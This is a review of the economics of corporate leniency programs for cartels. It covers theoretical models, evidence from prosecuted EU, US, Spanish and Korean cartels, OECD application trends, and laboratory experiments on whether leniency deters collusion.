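In *Divide et Impera* (2004), Spagnolo proposes giving the first firm to report all the fines that the others pay. He concludes that this "courageous" leniency deters cartels completely if the fines are high enough. In a cartel of two, this reward means q = 2, and in Chen and Rey's model any cartel can then survive. Each firm pays 100 half of the time and receives 100 the other half, so reporting every time costs them nothing on average. The results differ because Chen and Rey allow firms to agree to report together and then restart the cartel, a possibility they say most earlier work left out.

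Spagnolo's cap keeps rewards below the total of the other firms' fines, but it does not fully solve this, because the firms can still save money by reporting themselves. In the example, if the reward is above 60, two firms lose less by reporting every time than by staying silent, although they profit only if it exceeds 100.

Aubert, Rey and Kovacic (2005), in *The Impact of Leniency and Whistleblowing Programs on Cartels*, doubt that firms would do this. Executives who could go to prison would not want to confess every year, and an authority would probably notice if the same firms kept reporting. Larger cartels also need larger rewards to profit from the strategy. If five firms with the same fine and detection risk stay silent, they expect to pay 20 each, or 100 in total. If one reports and the other four pay 400 in total, the reward has to exceed 300 for the group to do better by reporting.

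These objections make moderately large rewards look safer than Chen and Rey's model implies, at least where managers face prison and authorities keep watching. But a reward may still be too small to break the most profitable cartels. If two firms earn 60 each per period, one will cheat and report only if the reward exceeds 80. If they are more patient, with d = 0.95, the reward has to exceed 680, because a firm that reports gives up many years of profit.

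Spagnolo also argues that "moderate" leniency, which reduces or cancels the fine without paying a reward, can deter some cartels. It protects a firm that cheats on the cartel from the fine, and it can also protect that firm from its partners, who could otherwise punish the cheating by reporting the cartel. With leniency, the cheat can report first. Leniency also makes it riskier to trust a partner. Chen and Rey's thresholds leave out this risk, because they assume that firms will collude whenever neither would gain by cheating, however much a firm would lose if its partner betrayed it. Spagnolo had argued earlier, in *Optimal Leniency Programs*, that moderate leniency could not affect organized crime.

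### Paying the employees

Aubert and colleagues suggest paying employees who report their firm. If each of five employees can claim a reward, the firm has to make silence worthwhile for all five, even if the authority pays only the first to report.

The effect is easy to add to the two-firm example. Suppose that five employees in each firm know about the cartel, that they stay for only one period, and that each could earn 2 by reporting it. Each firm then has to pay 10 per period to keep them quiet. These are the resulting thresholds:

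| Policy | Silent collusion survives above |
|---|---|
| No leniency or rewards | 26.7 |
| Full immunity for the first firm | 33.3 |
| Rewards for employees | 40.0 |
| Both | 50.0 |

Combining the two policies adds more than they do separately. Without immunity, a firm that undercuts its partner still has to pay its employees not to report the agreement. If immunity is available, the firm can report the cartel itself and avoid both the fine and these payments.

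Immunity matters even more if the employees stay for life. The firm can then spread the hush money over time, paying each employee 2 per period to forgo a reward of 10. But an employee who sees the firm cheat knows that the cartel is about to end and will demand the full 10 at once. Rewards alone therefore make collusion less profitable without making cheating more tempting. If the firm can avoid paying the 10 by reporting first, rewards again raise the threshold from 33.3 to 50.

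These figures are what remains after subtracting losses from retaliation, so the actual rewards would have to be larger. But if the cartel does not form, the authority may never have to pay them.

Aubert and colleagues also consider how rewards for informants might affect ordinary business. A colluding firm may keep an unproductive manager because, once dismissed, the manager would have no reason to stay silent. It may also keep useful information from staff who might notice the cartel. Employees may spend their time looking for evidence, and firms that share information for legitimate reasons may fear that somebody will report it as collusion. A penalty for false reports could discourage them, but it would also deter honest informants if the authority often misjudged the evidence. In the model, the authority can combine a reward and a penalty to deter false reports without deterring honest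 ones, as long as its rate of mistaking collusion for cooperation and its rate of making the reverse mistake add up to less than one.

Leniency may also explain why cartel members keep documents that could convict them. The authority would have little to find if they all destroyed their documents, but a firm without evidence cannot report, so a firm that suspects its partner of keeping some has reason to keep some too. Aubert and colleagues find that a cartel is less stable when its members keep evidence than when they all destroy it, because each member can then report the others without warning.

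### The cost to other investigations

Most of these models hold p fixed when the authority introduces leniency. Harrington and Chang let it change. They model many industries in which cartels form, collapse and sometimes form again, while an authority divides its staff between leniency applications and cases it finds in other ways.

In their model, the applications come from cartels that are already collapsing. Europe's record is similar, according to a count they received from the economist Jun Zhou. Of 110 European Commission cases from 1996 to 2012 in which a firm received leniency, only 13 involved an application before the cartel had ended. Prosecuting a cartel that has already ended can deter others, but it does not stop ongoing collusion, and it makes active cartels safer if it takes staff away from other investigations.

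In Chen and Rey's example, a modest loss of detection can cancel the benefit of leniency. Full immunity raises the threshold from 26.7 to 33.3 if p stays at 0.2. But if the extra work reduces p to 0.15, the threshold falls to 25, which is lower than before the program began, so more cartels survive.

Harrington and Chang find that leniency increases the number of cartels when penalties are low and a leniency case takes nearly as much work as any other. This can happen even if the authority chooses its other cases to keep cartels as rare as possible. They think some countries may have met both conditions. In 2007 the Commission's cartel unit had about 60 staff for 50 cartels. Chile's maximum fine was around $25 million when its authorities were pursuing a suspected chicken cartel in a market worth about $1 billion a year.

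Leniency makes collusion less attractive to members of a fragile cartel, who worry about the race to confess when it breaks up. Members of a stable cartel worry more about outside investigators, so they benefit if those investigators are busy. A leniency program can therefore leave fewer cartels but make the strongest ones last longer, which is why Harrington and Chang suggest using changes in cartel duration to test whether other enforcement has weakened.

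The process can also work in the authority's favor if leniency cases need little work. The program then deters some cartels without weakening other investigations, so the authority has fewer cartels to pursue and can give each case more attention, which deters still more. Leniency also reduces the number of cartels where the authority was finding hardly any before, because it displaces little other work. *Endogenous Antitrust Enforcement in the Presence of a Corporate Leniency Program* (Harrington and Chang, 2012), which presents an earlier version of the model, includes cases in which leniency makes cartels rarer even though no firm applies for it.

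In simulations by Alventosa and colleagues, too, raising the chance of an investigation reduces collusion more reliably than widening the gap between the first and second firms' fines. More generous leniency usually leaves firms with higher profits. The exception is when the chance of detection is very low, around 5 percent per period. Generous terms then do some good, because a cartel might never end without them.

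## Evidence from prosecuted cartels

It is hard to test these models against real cases because nobody can count the cartels that stay secret. Suppose a country has 100 active cartels and its antitrust authority finds and prosecutes 10 percent of them each year. If a leniency program halves the number of cartels and doubles the chance of finding each one, the authority will still prosecute 10 a year, the same number as if the program had done nothing. A fall in prosecutions could mean that there are fewer cartels or that the authority has become worse at finding them.

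Economists have asked how an effective leniency program should change the cases that authorities discover. They have looked mainly at how many cartels an authority discovers each year and how long those cartels had lasted.

### A surge and then a decline

When an authority gets better at detection, discoveries jump at first because it can find the backlog of cartels that formed under the old rules. Discoveries then fall as the backlog shrinks, and settle at a level that depends on how many new cartels form.

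Suppose that 20 cartels form each year. Each year the authority finds 10 percent of the active ones, and another 10 percent end undetected. The number of active cartels then settles at 100, and the authority finds 10 a year. If its detection rate doubles to 20 percent, it finds 20 in the first year. If firms keep forming 20 cartels a year, the number of active cartels gradually falls to 67, and discoveries settle at about 13 a year. Discoveries return to 10 a year only if the number of new cartels drops to 15 a year, so even a return to the old number of discoveries implies some deterrence, and a fall below it would be stronger evidence.

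Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, studied how the number of cartels discovered in the United States changed after the 1993 leniency reform. Borrell, García and colleagues (2022), in *Cartel destabilization effect of leniency programs*, describe his data as 207 cartels that the authorities discovered between 1985 and 2005. After allowing for the state of the economy, the level of fines and the Justice Department's budget, Miller found that discoveries peaked after the reform and then fell back to their earlier level. He concluded that the figures are consistent with leniency improving both detection and deterrence.

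Miller had only one reform in one country to study, and other policies changed at about the same time. New sentencing guidelines allowed much higher fines from 1991, and the Department began to prosecute international cartels around then. A backlog of such cartels could have produced a surge and then a decline even without the reform. Miller suggested that data from countries that adopted leniency at different times would give more reliable results.

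In a longer American record, leniency appears to have had less effect. *Price-Fixing Hits Home* (Levenstein and Suslow 2015) covers 524 cartels that the Justice Department prosecuted between 1961 and 2013. It analyzes 247 of them in detail, leaving out bid-rigging cases because their records often give the date of a single auction rather than the life of the whole conspiracy. The stronger leniency policy of 1993 had no significant effect on how often cartels broke up. Cartels did break up more often when real interest rates were high, as theory predicts for firms that care less about future profits. There was some association between the 1993 policy and a lower rate of cartel formation, but formation is hard to measure near the end of the period because a cartel that formed in 2010 and was still secret in 2013 would be missing from the data.

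### Why longer cartels can be a good sign

Harrington and Chang (2009), in *Modeling the Birth and Death of Cartels*, proposed looking at how long cartels last instead. They argue that if a new policy works, the cartels that prosecutors discover soon afterwards should have lasted longer than those discovered before it.

Suppose fragile cartels last three years on average, sturdy ones last nine, and the authority has been finding equal numbers of each. The average discovered cartel has then lasted six years. If a better policy makes the fragile cartels collapse at once, before the authority can find them, the authority finds only sturdy ones and the average rises to nine.

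The later effect is harder to predict. As the policy weakens the sturdy cartels too, their average life may fall to five years, below the original six. If it falls only to seven, the average discovered cartel would have lasted longer than before the policy, even though the policy had eliminated every fragile cartel and shortened the life of the rest. A rise in duration soon after the change is therefore a more dependable sign than a later fall, and leniency in particular can either raise or lower duration in the long run.

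This method assumes that the authority is equally likely to find any active cartel. Discovered cartels have lasted between five and eight years on average, depending on the study, as Harrington explains in Knowledge at Wharton's *Are Antitrust Officials Using a Flawed Framework to Find Cartels*. Carefully hidden cartels may last much longer and never enter the figures, which would make the average too low. Others may collapse within months, before anybody investigates them, which would make it too high. Harrington and Wei developed a way to put limits on the error in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us*. But leniency also changes which cartels the authority finds, because it makes discovery more likely for those with a member who is ready to talk. A change in average duration may come partly from that shift.

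### What happened in Europe

Brenner (2009) examined 61 cartels that the European Commission fined between 1990 and 2003. According to Hinloopen, Onderstal and Soetevent (2023) in *Corporate Leniency Programs for Antitrust*, he found that after the Commission's leniency program began in 1996, fines rose and investigations became about a year and a half shorter, but the Commission did not detect more cartels, and those it detected had not lasted longer than those detected earlier. Leniency seems to have given the Commission better evidence without deterring many cartels, which is plausible because the 1996 rules offered little certainty.

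The 2002 reform, which guaranteed full immunity to the first firm to report before an investigation, has looked more effective. Zhou (2011), in *Evaluating Leniency with Missing Information on Undetected Cartels*, studied 126 EU cartels and found that average duration rose immediately after the reform, as Harrington and Chang's theory predicts. He objected that Brenner had defined the short run as the program's first three years without any theoretical reason. Zhou instead measured the short-run effect from cartels that began before the reform and ended after it, and the long-run effect from cartels that began afterwards. But only five EU cartels in his data had formed after the reform, so he also used 40 American cartels formed after the 1993 policy to estimate the long-run effect.

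CORDIS's *The Cost of Uncertaincy*, a report on a research project up to May 2025, covers 151 cartel cases that ended in convictions between 1996 and 2021. The average duration of discovered cartels rose soon after the 2002 reform and later declined. Cartels formed after the reform lasted 65 percent less time than those formed before it. The researcher takes this as strong evidence that the reform destabilized cartels.

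In these studies, the whole EU received each reform on the same day, so anything else that changed at about that time could explain the results. Borrell, García and colleagues (2024), in *Short and Long Run Effects of Leniency Programs on Cartel Stability*, tried to solve this problem with a method called difference-in-differences. They compared changes in the EU with changes in Spain over years when only one of them had leniency. Spain introduced a similar program for domestic cartels in 2008, twelve years after the EU. The study's data contain 243 cases, 151 from the EU and 92 from Spain.

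The authors divided the cartels into three groups. Their 2022 working paper gives the averages:

| When the cartel operated | Cases | Average duration |
|---|---|---|
| Ended before leniency was available | 52 | 7.0 years |
| Began before leniency and ended after its introduction | 89 | 12.4 years |
| Began and ended with leniency in force | 76 | 4.4 years |

After adjusting for industry, the number of firms and other differences, they estimate that leniency increased the duration of discovered cartels by about 98 percent in the short run and reduced it by about 57 percent in the long run. Choi and Hahn found both effects in 619 Korean cartels, but Feinberg and colleagues found a smaller and mixed long-run effect in 388 Korean cases.

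### A problem with sorting cartels by date

Part of this pattern would appear even if leniency had no effect, because the cartels active on any given date tend to be long ones. Suppose two cartels form every year, one lasting two years and the other ten, so that the average cartel lasts six. On the day a leniency program begins, about two short cartels and ten long ones are active, and these last 8.7 years on average from start to finish.

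Now suppose a researcher collects the data ten years later. About eight short cartels have begun and ended since the program started, but almost no long ones have had time to do so. The average duration of cartels that formed under the program is therefore close to two years. Cartels seem to have become more durable at first and then much less durable, though no firm has changed its behavior.

The Spanish data end in 2018, exactly ten years after Spain's program began. The EU data cover a longer period, but a case enters them only after the Commission finishes its investigation, which takes about four years on average. Comparing the EU with Spain does not remove this bias, because Borrell and colleagues sorted the Spanish cartels in the same way. Zhou's long-run estimate and the 65 percent figure for the 2002 reform have the same weakness.

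It is unclear how much of the estimated effect this explains. Sorting cartels by the date of discovery would avoid much of the problem. Brenner's test came closer to that approach and found no increase in duration, but he had few cases and studied the weaker 1996 program. The fall in average duration after 2002 is probably real to some degree, but the estimates of its size are less reliable.

Jochem and colleagues tried another comparison group, EU cartels that the Commission had found on its own. They compared these with cartels that reported themselves, before and after 2002, and estimated that the duration of self-reported cartels fell by 87 percent. Hinloopen and colleagues and Borrell and colleagues both reject this comparison. Firms decide whether to report, so the two sets of cartels probably differed in other ways.

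Even a perfect estimate of how leniency affects discovered cartels would not show how it affects undetected ones. Borrell and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether leniency makes the most stable undetected cartels even more stable, as it can in some models.

### Signs outside the case files

Some researchers have looked for the effects of leniency without relying on how long discovered cartels lasted. For example, if leniency makes collusion less profitable, firms may merge with their rivals instead. Marx and Zhou, in *Dynamics of mergers*, studied mergers between members of the same cartel. Before the EU's leniency program began in July 1996, most of these mergers took place while the firms were still colluding. Once it had begun, the great majority took place after one of the firms had left the cartel.

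This suggests that leniency made cartels harder to sustain, but customers may not have gained much, since a merger can also keep prices high and is often legal. Hinloopen and colleagues report that Heim and colleagues found that when countries adopted an effective leniency program, domestic firms responded by buying more minority stakes in other firms. A firm that owns part of its rival gains less by undercutting it, so some of these purchases may have helped sustain cartels.

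Klein (2010) measured how strongly firms compete in different industries and countries, and found that competition increased where governments had adopted leniency. This approach avoids the problem of unseen cartels, since secret collusion should also weaken measured competition. However, governments that introduce leniency often strengthen their competition policy in other ways, and the effects are hard to separate. In Levenstein and Suslow's earlier study of international cartels, *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, the chance that a cartel would end, from any cause, rose significantly after 1995, but authorities were expanding their efforts against such cartels generally in those years.

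### Do cartel members race to confess?

Officials often describe leniency as a race. Scott Hammond, a former head of criminal enforcement at the US Antitrust Division, said it creates "tension and mistrust among the cartel members". Zhou (2016), in *The Dynamics of Leniency Application and the Knock-on Effect of Cartel Enforcement*, compared this description with the dates in European Commission decisions on 127 cartels from 1996 to 2014. Of 338 leniency applications, 184 (54 percent) came after the Commission had opened an investigation, usually with surprise inspections (dawn raids). Applications within a cartel came an average of 32 weeks apart. Zhou also cites an estimate that 80 to 90 percent of American applications come after an investigation has begun.

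The European percentage is a share of applications, not of cartels, so it doesn't show that the Commission discovered most of these cartels without help. If one member of a four-firm cartel reports it and the other three apply after the raid, 75 percent of the applications are late even though leniency exposed the cartel. The cartels in Zhou's data averaged 2.7 applications each, so if one firm in every cartel had confessed before the investigation and the other applicants had waited, 62 percent of applications would have been late. The American estimate is harder to explain this way, because only one firm per conspiracy can receive leniency in the United States.

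A more useful measure is the share of cartels that at least one member reported before an investigation. This share was 24 percent for cartels that the Commission detected between July 1996 and February 2002, and it nearly tripled after the reform. Zhou also found, after allowing for economic conditions and firms' past experience with the authorities, that the reform increased the rate of applications before an investigation opened but not afterwards, as one would expect if firms were responding to the new guarantee of full immunity for coming forward early.

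The share of cartel cases that start with a leniency application can rise without more firms confessing, if the authority looks for fewer cartels itself. Borrell and colleagues calculate that leniency applications started 51 percent of EU cases under the 1996 program, 72 percent under the 2002 version and 94 percent under the 2006 version. Over the same versions, the share of cases that the Commission started on its own initiative fell from 33 percent to 6 percent.

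Zhou and Gartner found in *Delays in Leniency Application* that conspirators in European cases often apply long after their cartel has collapsed. By then the cartel earns them nothing, so they have less to lose by confessing, but the danger that someone else will confess or that the authorities will find the evidence may also seem remote. In Harrington's model, each firm has its own information about how strong a case the authority could build without a confession. A firm may wait for years until new information suggests that the case is strong, and then apply at once because it suspects that its former partners have learned the same.

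A raid on one cartel can prompt firms to apply for leniency in another. Zhou examined 176 applications in EU cartels that shared members with other cartels. In 78 of them, or 44 percent, the firm applied within six months of a dawn raid on a different cartel that included at least one of the same firms. By contrast, opening an investigation had no detectable effect on the rate of applications in the market under investigation. After a raid, firms may have feared that investigators would find evidence of their other cartels in the seized files, or that a partner under investigation would confess to everything. They were not responding to a special discount for reporting further cartels, because the Commission has no equivalent of the American amnesty plus.

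The evidence fits a slower, less regular process than a race to confess. Cartel members can live with the risk of betrayal for a long time, and many confess only when an outside event makes that risk seem urgent.

### Leniency inflation

First-in rules depend on a large difference in reward between confessing first and confessing later. In Europe that difference may have shrunk. *Challenges and co-ordination of leniency programmes* (Marvão 2018) reports that 52 percent of firms the Commission convicted of cartel offenses between 1998 and October 2014 received some reduction in their fines for leniency. The share grew from 14 percent in 1999 to 82 percent in 2013, and the average reduction from 23 percent in 1998 to 61 percent in 2012. Marvão and Spagnolo call this trend "leniency inflation".

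One concern is that an authority with too many cartels to prosecute will grant discounts to finish its cases quickly, which reduces the fines for collusion and leads to more cartels. Chen and Rey's model supports the concern about generous discounts for later applicants.

However, the averages may exaggerate the problem. If three members of a cartel receive reductions of 100, 50 and 30 percent, all of which the Commission's published rules allow, the average is 60 percent, but the first firm still does much better than the others. Fines also rose, so a growing discount does not prove that cartels had become cheaper to join. In the data of Borrell and colleagues, average fines per EU cartel case, before any leniency discount and in 2010 prices, were €126 million in the years without leniency and €412 million under the leniency programs. A 61 percent reduction would still leave about €161 million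 of the larger amount. Part of the increase probably comes from larger cartels and stricter rules on fines, so a bigger fine may not mean a bigger loss relative to the profits from collusion.

Repeat offenders could be a clearer sign that firms exploit the leniency program. Marvão studied 510 firms in 117 EU cartels and found that the Commission had fined 89 of them more than once. Some had belonged to as many as nine cartels. Repeat offenders received larger fine reductions than other firms, and she suggests that they may learn "how to play the leniency game".

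But most of these firms had been in several cartels at the same time. Only 10 had started a new cartel after the Commission began investigating an earlier one, and only 5 after it had fined them. These few come closest to the strategy of colluding, confessing and starting again, and they make up about 1 percent of the sample. The true number is probably higher, since some later cartels may still be secret. A firm that reports several cartels at once may be cleaning up its business after its lawyers found the first, which Marvão notes would be a good outcome.

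The amount of work each case takes also matters, because leniency can crowd out other investigations if it saves the authority little work. Brenner found that the 1996 program shortened investigations, but later studies have not confirmed this. Vanhaverbeke and Buts found no significant difference in length between the three versions of the EU program. Borrell and colleagues found weak evidence that investigations became longer, perhaps because applicants supply more documents for officials to read. They are right to call it weak, because the length of investigations in the EU and Spain was already following different trends before leniency was introduced, which makes comparing lengths between the two unreliable.

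### Fewer applications since 2015

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, collects figures from competition authorities in 66 jurisdictions, 61 of which now have a leniency program. It published ten years of data in December 2025. The table gives the yearly change in the number of leniency applications, leaving out the United States, and the approximate level that these changes imply if the number for 2015 is set at 100:

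| Year | Change from the year before | Level (2015 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | −17% | 83 |
| 2017 | −10% | 75 |
| 2018 | +5% | 78 |
| 2019 | −14% | 67 |
| 2020 | −46% | 36 |
| 2021 | +12% | 41 |
| 2022 | +23% | 50 |
| 2023 | +58% | 79 |
| 2024 | −20% | 63 |

The pandemic probably explains much of the collapse in leniency applications in 2020. Authorities carried out 64 percent fewer dawn raids that year, so cartel members had less to fear from staying silent. But applications had been falling for most of the previous five years, and they stayed low in 2021 even though raids more than doubled.

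Deterrence is the most hopeful explanation for the longer decline. The Commission imposed record fines on truck makers in 2016, and other very large penalties followed in the next two years. Ferrari and Crofts (2025) report in *Global antitrust enforcement on the wane, OECD head says* that the head of the OECD, at a conference in December 2025, mentioned stronger deterrence and the growing complexity of cases as possible reasons for the general fall in antitrust cases. A decline is also normal once a new program has worked through its backlog of old cartels.

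Other explanations are less comforting. Customers in Europe can now claim damages more easily, which makes confession more expensive. Prison sentences may have taught some conspirators to hide their cartels better and watch one another more closely. Authorities that came to depend on leniency may also have neglected their own investigations, so firms no longer expect to be caught. In *The Future of Effective Leniency Programmes*, a background note for an OECD meeting, Lapenta (2023) recommends using a wide range of detection methods to avoid depending on leniency.

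Application counts cannot show which explanation is right, because applications would fall whether deterrence was working or authorities were neglecting detection. Independent searches for suspicious patterns in prices and bids might help. Deterrence would be more believable if authorities found few cartels where they had once found many, but if they still found plenty, it would be more likely that firms had stopped confessing because they felt safe.

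None of the slower changes easily explains why applications jumped 58 percent in 2023 and then fell, either. The numbers are small enough for a few countries to move the total. The OECD (2025) counted 383 applications worldwide in 2023, the most since 2016.

The OECD's series ends in 2024, and the available figures for 2025 measure something different. A&O Shearman's *Antitrust enforcement report* (2026), a law firm's international survey, attributes 11 percent of that year's enforcement actions to leniency applicants and 3 percent to whistleblowers. The firm could not establish how another 29 percent began. The survey also covers abuse of a dominant position, which usually involves no accomplice who could report it, so leniency probably started a larger share of the cartel cases. Authorities decided 26 leniency cases in 2025, up from 21 in 2024, according to the firm's *Strengthening investigative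 powers signifies a continued appetite for enforcement*. Many of the confessions in those cases were probably several years old, so the increase may reflect the recovery in applications after the pandemic more than any recent change in companies' willingness to confess.

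## Laboratory tests of leniency

In a laboratory market, researchers can count every cartel, including those that nobody reports or detects. They pay volunteers, usually students, to play firms, and they randomly assign the volunteers to different laws, so a difference in behavior is probably due to the law.

### A cartel in a computer room

Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2008), in *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust*, used a fairly typical design. They recruited 390 students in Stockholm and Rome and matched most of them anonymously in pairs that met repeatedly. In each round, both students in a pair chose a price between 0 and 12. If they competed, each could expect to charge 3 and earn 100 points, worth half a euro. If both charged 9, each earned 180. But a student who charged 7 against a partner's 9 earned 296 and left the partner with 20.

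Before choosing prices, the students could form a cartel. If both clicked to talk, they had 30 seconds to exchange price proposals. The lowest of their final proposals became the agreed price, but neither had to charge it. Once they had talked, each could be fined 200 points, and the computer had a 10 percent chance per round of exposing a cartel that nobody had reported.

Either student could report the cartel secretly before seeing the partner's price, or openly afterward. Without leniency, a student who reported paid the full fine too. With leniency, a student who reported alone paid nothing, and if both reported, each paid half the fine. After each round, the pair had an 85 percent chance of staying together.

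Students were in a cartel in 96 percent of rounds when no law prohibited cartels. Fines reduced this to 58 percent, and fines combined with leniency to 26 percent. Under leniency, students who undercut their partner also secretly reported the cartel about 70 percent of the time, but they almost never did so with fines alone. Leniency also made convicted pairs less likely to form another cartel.

Apesteguia, Dufwenberg and Selten (2003), in *Blowing the Whistle*, put 156 people in groups of three for a single round. Each person acted as a firm and chose a price from 91 to 100, and only the cheapest firm sold anything. If all three voted for a meeting, they could chat for ten minutes. There were no inspections, so a group paid fines only if a member reported it. Cartels formed in 67 percent of groups without leniency and 50 percent with it, a difference that could easily be chance. The effect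 on prices was clearer. The average market price was 96.6 without leniency and 93.7 with it, compared with 92.3 in groups that could not talk.

The fine in this experiment was 10 percent of a firm's revenue. A firm whose partners had undercut it had no revenue, so even without leniency it could report them in revenge at no cost. Every cartel whose market price fell below 100 was reported.

Hinloopen and Soetevent (2008), in *Laboratory Evidence on the Effectiveness of Corporate Leniency Programs*, also used groups of three but kept them together for many rounds, with a 15 percent chance of detection in each. The second firm to report had its fine halved. Leniency led to fewer cartels and lower prices, and no cartel lasted longer than one round. Leniency did not make convicted groups less likely to collude again, perhaps because firms could report only after prices became public. In the experiment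 with pairs, most convictions under leniency came from secret reports, which probably damaged trust more.

### Deterrence without detection

Leniency could have worked in these experiments just by making it more profitable to cheat. In *Trust, Leniency and Deterrence*, Bigoni and colleagues tried to separate this effect from the fear of being cheated. They analyzed 256 students playing the same game in pairs, including some from their first experiment. In the most important sessions, the fine was 1,000 points, or five euros, and the computer never detected a cartel, so students paid the fine only if one of them reported the cartel.

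Standard theory predicts that leniency will have no effect here. If nobody can detect the cartel, a firm that undercuts its partner has no fine to escape, so immunity does not make cheating more profitable. In Chen and Rey's model, for example, full immunity leaves the threshold for collusion unchanged when p is zero.

Students tried to form cartels 25.8 percentage points less often with leniency than with the same fine alone, and nearly 50 points less often than students who faced no law.

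Bigoni and colleagues explain this by how much trust a cartel needs. Suppose two students agree to charge 9. If the partner keeps the agreement, a student who also keeps it earns 180 points per round, or 1,200 over the expected life of the pair. A student who charges 7 instead earns 296 once and 100 per round afterward, or 863 in total, which is 337 less. If the partner charges 7, a student who keeps the agreement earns 20 that round, which is 151 less than the 171 earned by also charging 7. A student should therefore keep the agreement only if the chance that the partner will keep it is above 151/(151 + 337), or 31 percent.

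With leniency, a partner who cheats will also report. A loyal student then pays the full 1,000, while one who cheats and reports at the same time as the partner pays 500. Staying loyal to a partner who cheats now costs 651 instead of 151, so a student needs to be 651/(651 + 337), or 66 percent, sure that the partner will stay loyal. The cartel is as profitable as before if both students keep to it, but each must be about twice as confident in the other.

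The students had good reason to worry. In the leniency sessions, students undercut a partner without detection 20 times, and each time the student who did so also secretly reported the cartel. Without leniency, this happened about once in 186 cases.

The result suggests that an authority could deter crimes it has no means of finding, as long as accomplices can report each other and the penalty is heavy. When leniency was available, the size of the fine mattered more than the chance of detection. Raising that chance from zero to 2 percent reduced attempts to form a cartel by 16 percentage points under fines alone. Under leniency, attempts fell by only 2.9 points, which could be random variation, although the share of pairs that actually started a cartel fell from 9.1 to 4 percent. Attempts under leniency rose by 9.3 points when the fine was cut from 1,000 to 200 and the chance of detection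 was raised from 2 to 10 percent, which left the average penalty from inspections the same. Hinloopen and colleagues report that another laboratory study also found leniency more effective with high fines and rare detection than with low fines and frequent detection.

Fear of betrayal is still an inference from comparing treatments, not something students reported. A fine of 1,000 without leniency also reduced attempts by about 24 points when detection was impossible, although hardly anyone would pay 1,000 to report a partner. Students who faced fines had read that cartels were illegal, while those who faced no law had not, and some may have obeyed the rule for its own sake. The 25.8-point gap between the two groups with fines is therefore better evidence than the larger gap with the group that faced no law. Even the 25.8-point gap may partly reflect a dislike of being betrayed, beyond the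 money lost.

The European record also suggests that this fear is weaker outside the laboratory, where many cartel members confess only after an investigation or another outside event. In every round of the experiment, the screen showed a button for betraying the partner.

### The cartels that remain

In the first experiment by Bigoni and colleagues, leniency reduced the number of cartels much more than it reduced prices. The average price was 4.85 with leniency, compared with 5.35 under fines alone and 4.92 with no law. The cartels that formed despite the law were better at keeping prices up. Members undercut the agreed price 56 percent of the time with no law, 42 percent under fines alone and 37 percent under leniency.

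The difference between the last two figures could be chance, so the experiment shows that cartels were more stable under leniency than with no law, but not that they were more stable than under fines alone. The average price inside cartels was higher under leniency (7.0) than under fines (6.1), but a secret report ended the cartel, so the average excludes the price war that followed. In a pair's first round of collusion, prices were slightly lower under leniency than under fines.

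Part of the explanation may be that the least committed pairs never formed a cartel. Students may also have learned what happened after a betrayal. Those who undercut a partner after at least one round of successful collusion then averaged 119 points per round under leniency, compared with 160 under fines alone.

Without leniency, reporting could help hold a cartel together, apparently because the threat of revenge made collusion safer. Students whose partners had cheated them reported openly in 29 percent of cases, although they lost 200 points each time. When the researchers removed the option to report, the share of students who tried to form a cartel fell from 59 to 32 percent.

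Hinloopen and Soetevent found the opposite. Under leniency, members of surviving cartels cheated more often and undercut each other by more. The students in that experiment kept the same partners throughout, so they may never have recovered from an early betrayal, whereas those in the other experiment could start again with new partners. Leniency can therefore strengthen the remaining cartels in some settings, but the conflicting results leave it unclear how general this effect is.

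Paying rewards largely removed the problem in the repeated game. When a student who reported alone also received the partner's fine, the average price fell to 3.97. Students formed 120 cartels and reported 118 of them in the first round. Many seem to have formed a cartel just to betray their partner. No pair took turns reporting and collecting the reward, although in theory firms can collude this way. Rewards did worse in the single-round experiment by Apesteguia and colleagues, where 75 percent of groups formed cartels and the average price was 95.7, about the same as without leniency. Participants may have hoped to outwit the others, and they had no later rounds to learn that the others hoped to do the same.

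### When participants can talk freely

Participants in an experiment can't get to know a partner well by exchanging numbers for 30 seconds. Real cartel members typically meet at least every quarter, and they can reassure each other, settle disputes and talk about other things.

In *Leniency Programs and the Design of Antitrust* (2021), Dijkstra, Haan and Schoonbeek let pairs of students write whatever they liked to each other. They found that leniency had little effect, and that few of the students cheated or reported.

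Earlier experiments had treated a unanimous vote to talk as a cartel, whatever the participants then said. In *The Leniency Rule Revisited* (Andres, Bruttel and Friedrichsen, 2021), a chat window opened automatically for three firms, and a fourth participant played the competition authority. After an inspection, the authority read the messages, looked at the prices and decided whom to fine. The authority earned more for agreeing with a competition lawyer, who later judged every market. Firms could therefore chat harmlessly without risking a fine.

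The lawyer judged that cartels existed in 43 percent of rounds without leniency and 39 percent with it. Members reported 4 of 32 cartels without leniency and 10 of 44 with it. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the firms' messages were much the same under both rules.

The table compares the four experiments that put a law with leniency beside one without it and report both cartels and prices:

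| Experiment | Firms | Chance of detection per round | Communication | Cartels without and with leniency | Average price without and with leniency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apesteguia and colleagues | 3 | None | Free chat, one round only | 67% and 50% of groups | 96.6 and 93.7 |
| Hinloopen and Soetevent | 3 | 15% | Price proposals | Fewer with leniency | Lower with leniency |
| Bigoni and colleagues | 2 | 10% | Price proposals | 58% and 26% of rounds | 5.35 and 4.85 |
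| Andres and colleagues | 3 | 10% | Free chat | 43% and 39% of rounds | 6.70 and 6.59 |

Andres and colleagues had only 50 markets, so they could have missed a moderate effect. Given how much their markets varied, leniency might have reduced the share of rounds with a cartel by around 20 percentage points, but probably not by the 32 points that Bigoni and colleagues found.

Andres and colleagues suspect that voting exaggerated the effect of leniency in earlier work. If each of three firms votes for a cartel 90 percent of the time, all three agree in 73 percent of cases. If each becomes slightly more cautious and votes for it 80 percent of the time, they agree in only 51 percent. In Hinloopen and Soetevent's experiment, the share of firms that wanted a cartel was the same with and without leniency, but a single firm blocked the cartel especially often under leniency.

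Voting cannot be the whole explanation, because Dijkstra and colleagues also used it and still found little effect. Free talk probably matters because it builds the trust that leniency is meant to destroy. In the calculation above, if a friendly conversation made a student 80 percent sure of the partner, that would be enough to sustain the cartel even with leniency. Talk may have this effect only when people deal with each other repeatedly, since those who chatted before a single round still set lower prices under leniency.

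### Adding damages

Lufthansa reported the air cargo cartel and received full immunity from fines, but the railway company Deutsche Bahn then sued it for €1.76 billion in damages, according to Bodnar, Fremerey and colleagues. In their experiment, the prospect of damages led to fewer cartels but made the remaining ones more stable. Both effects were much weaker when participants could chat freely.

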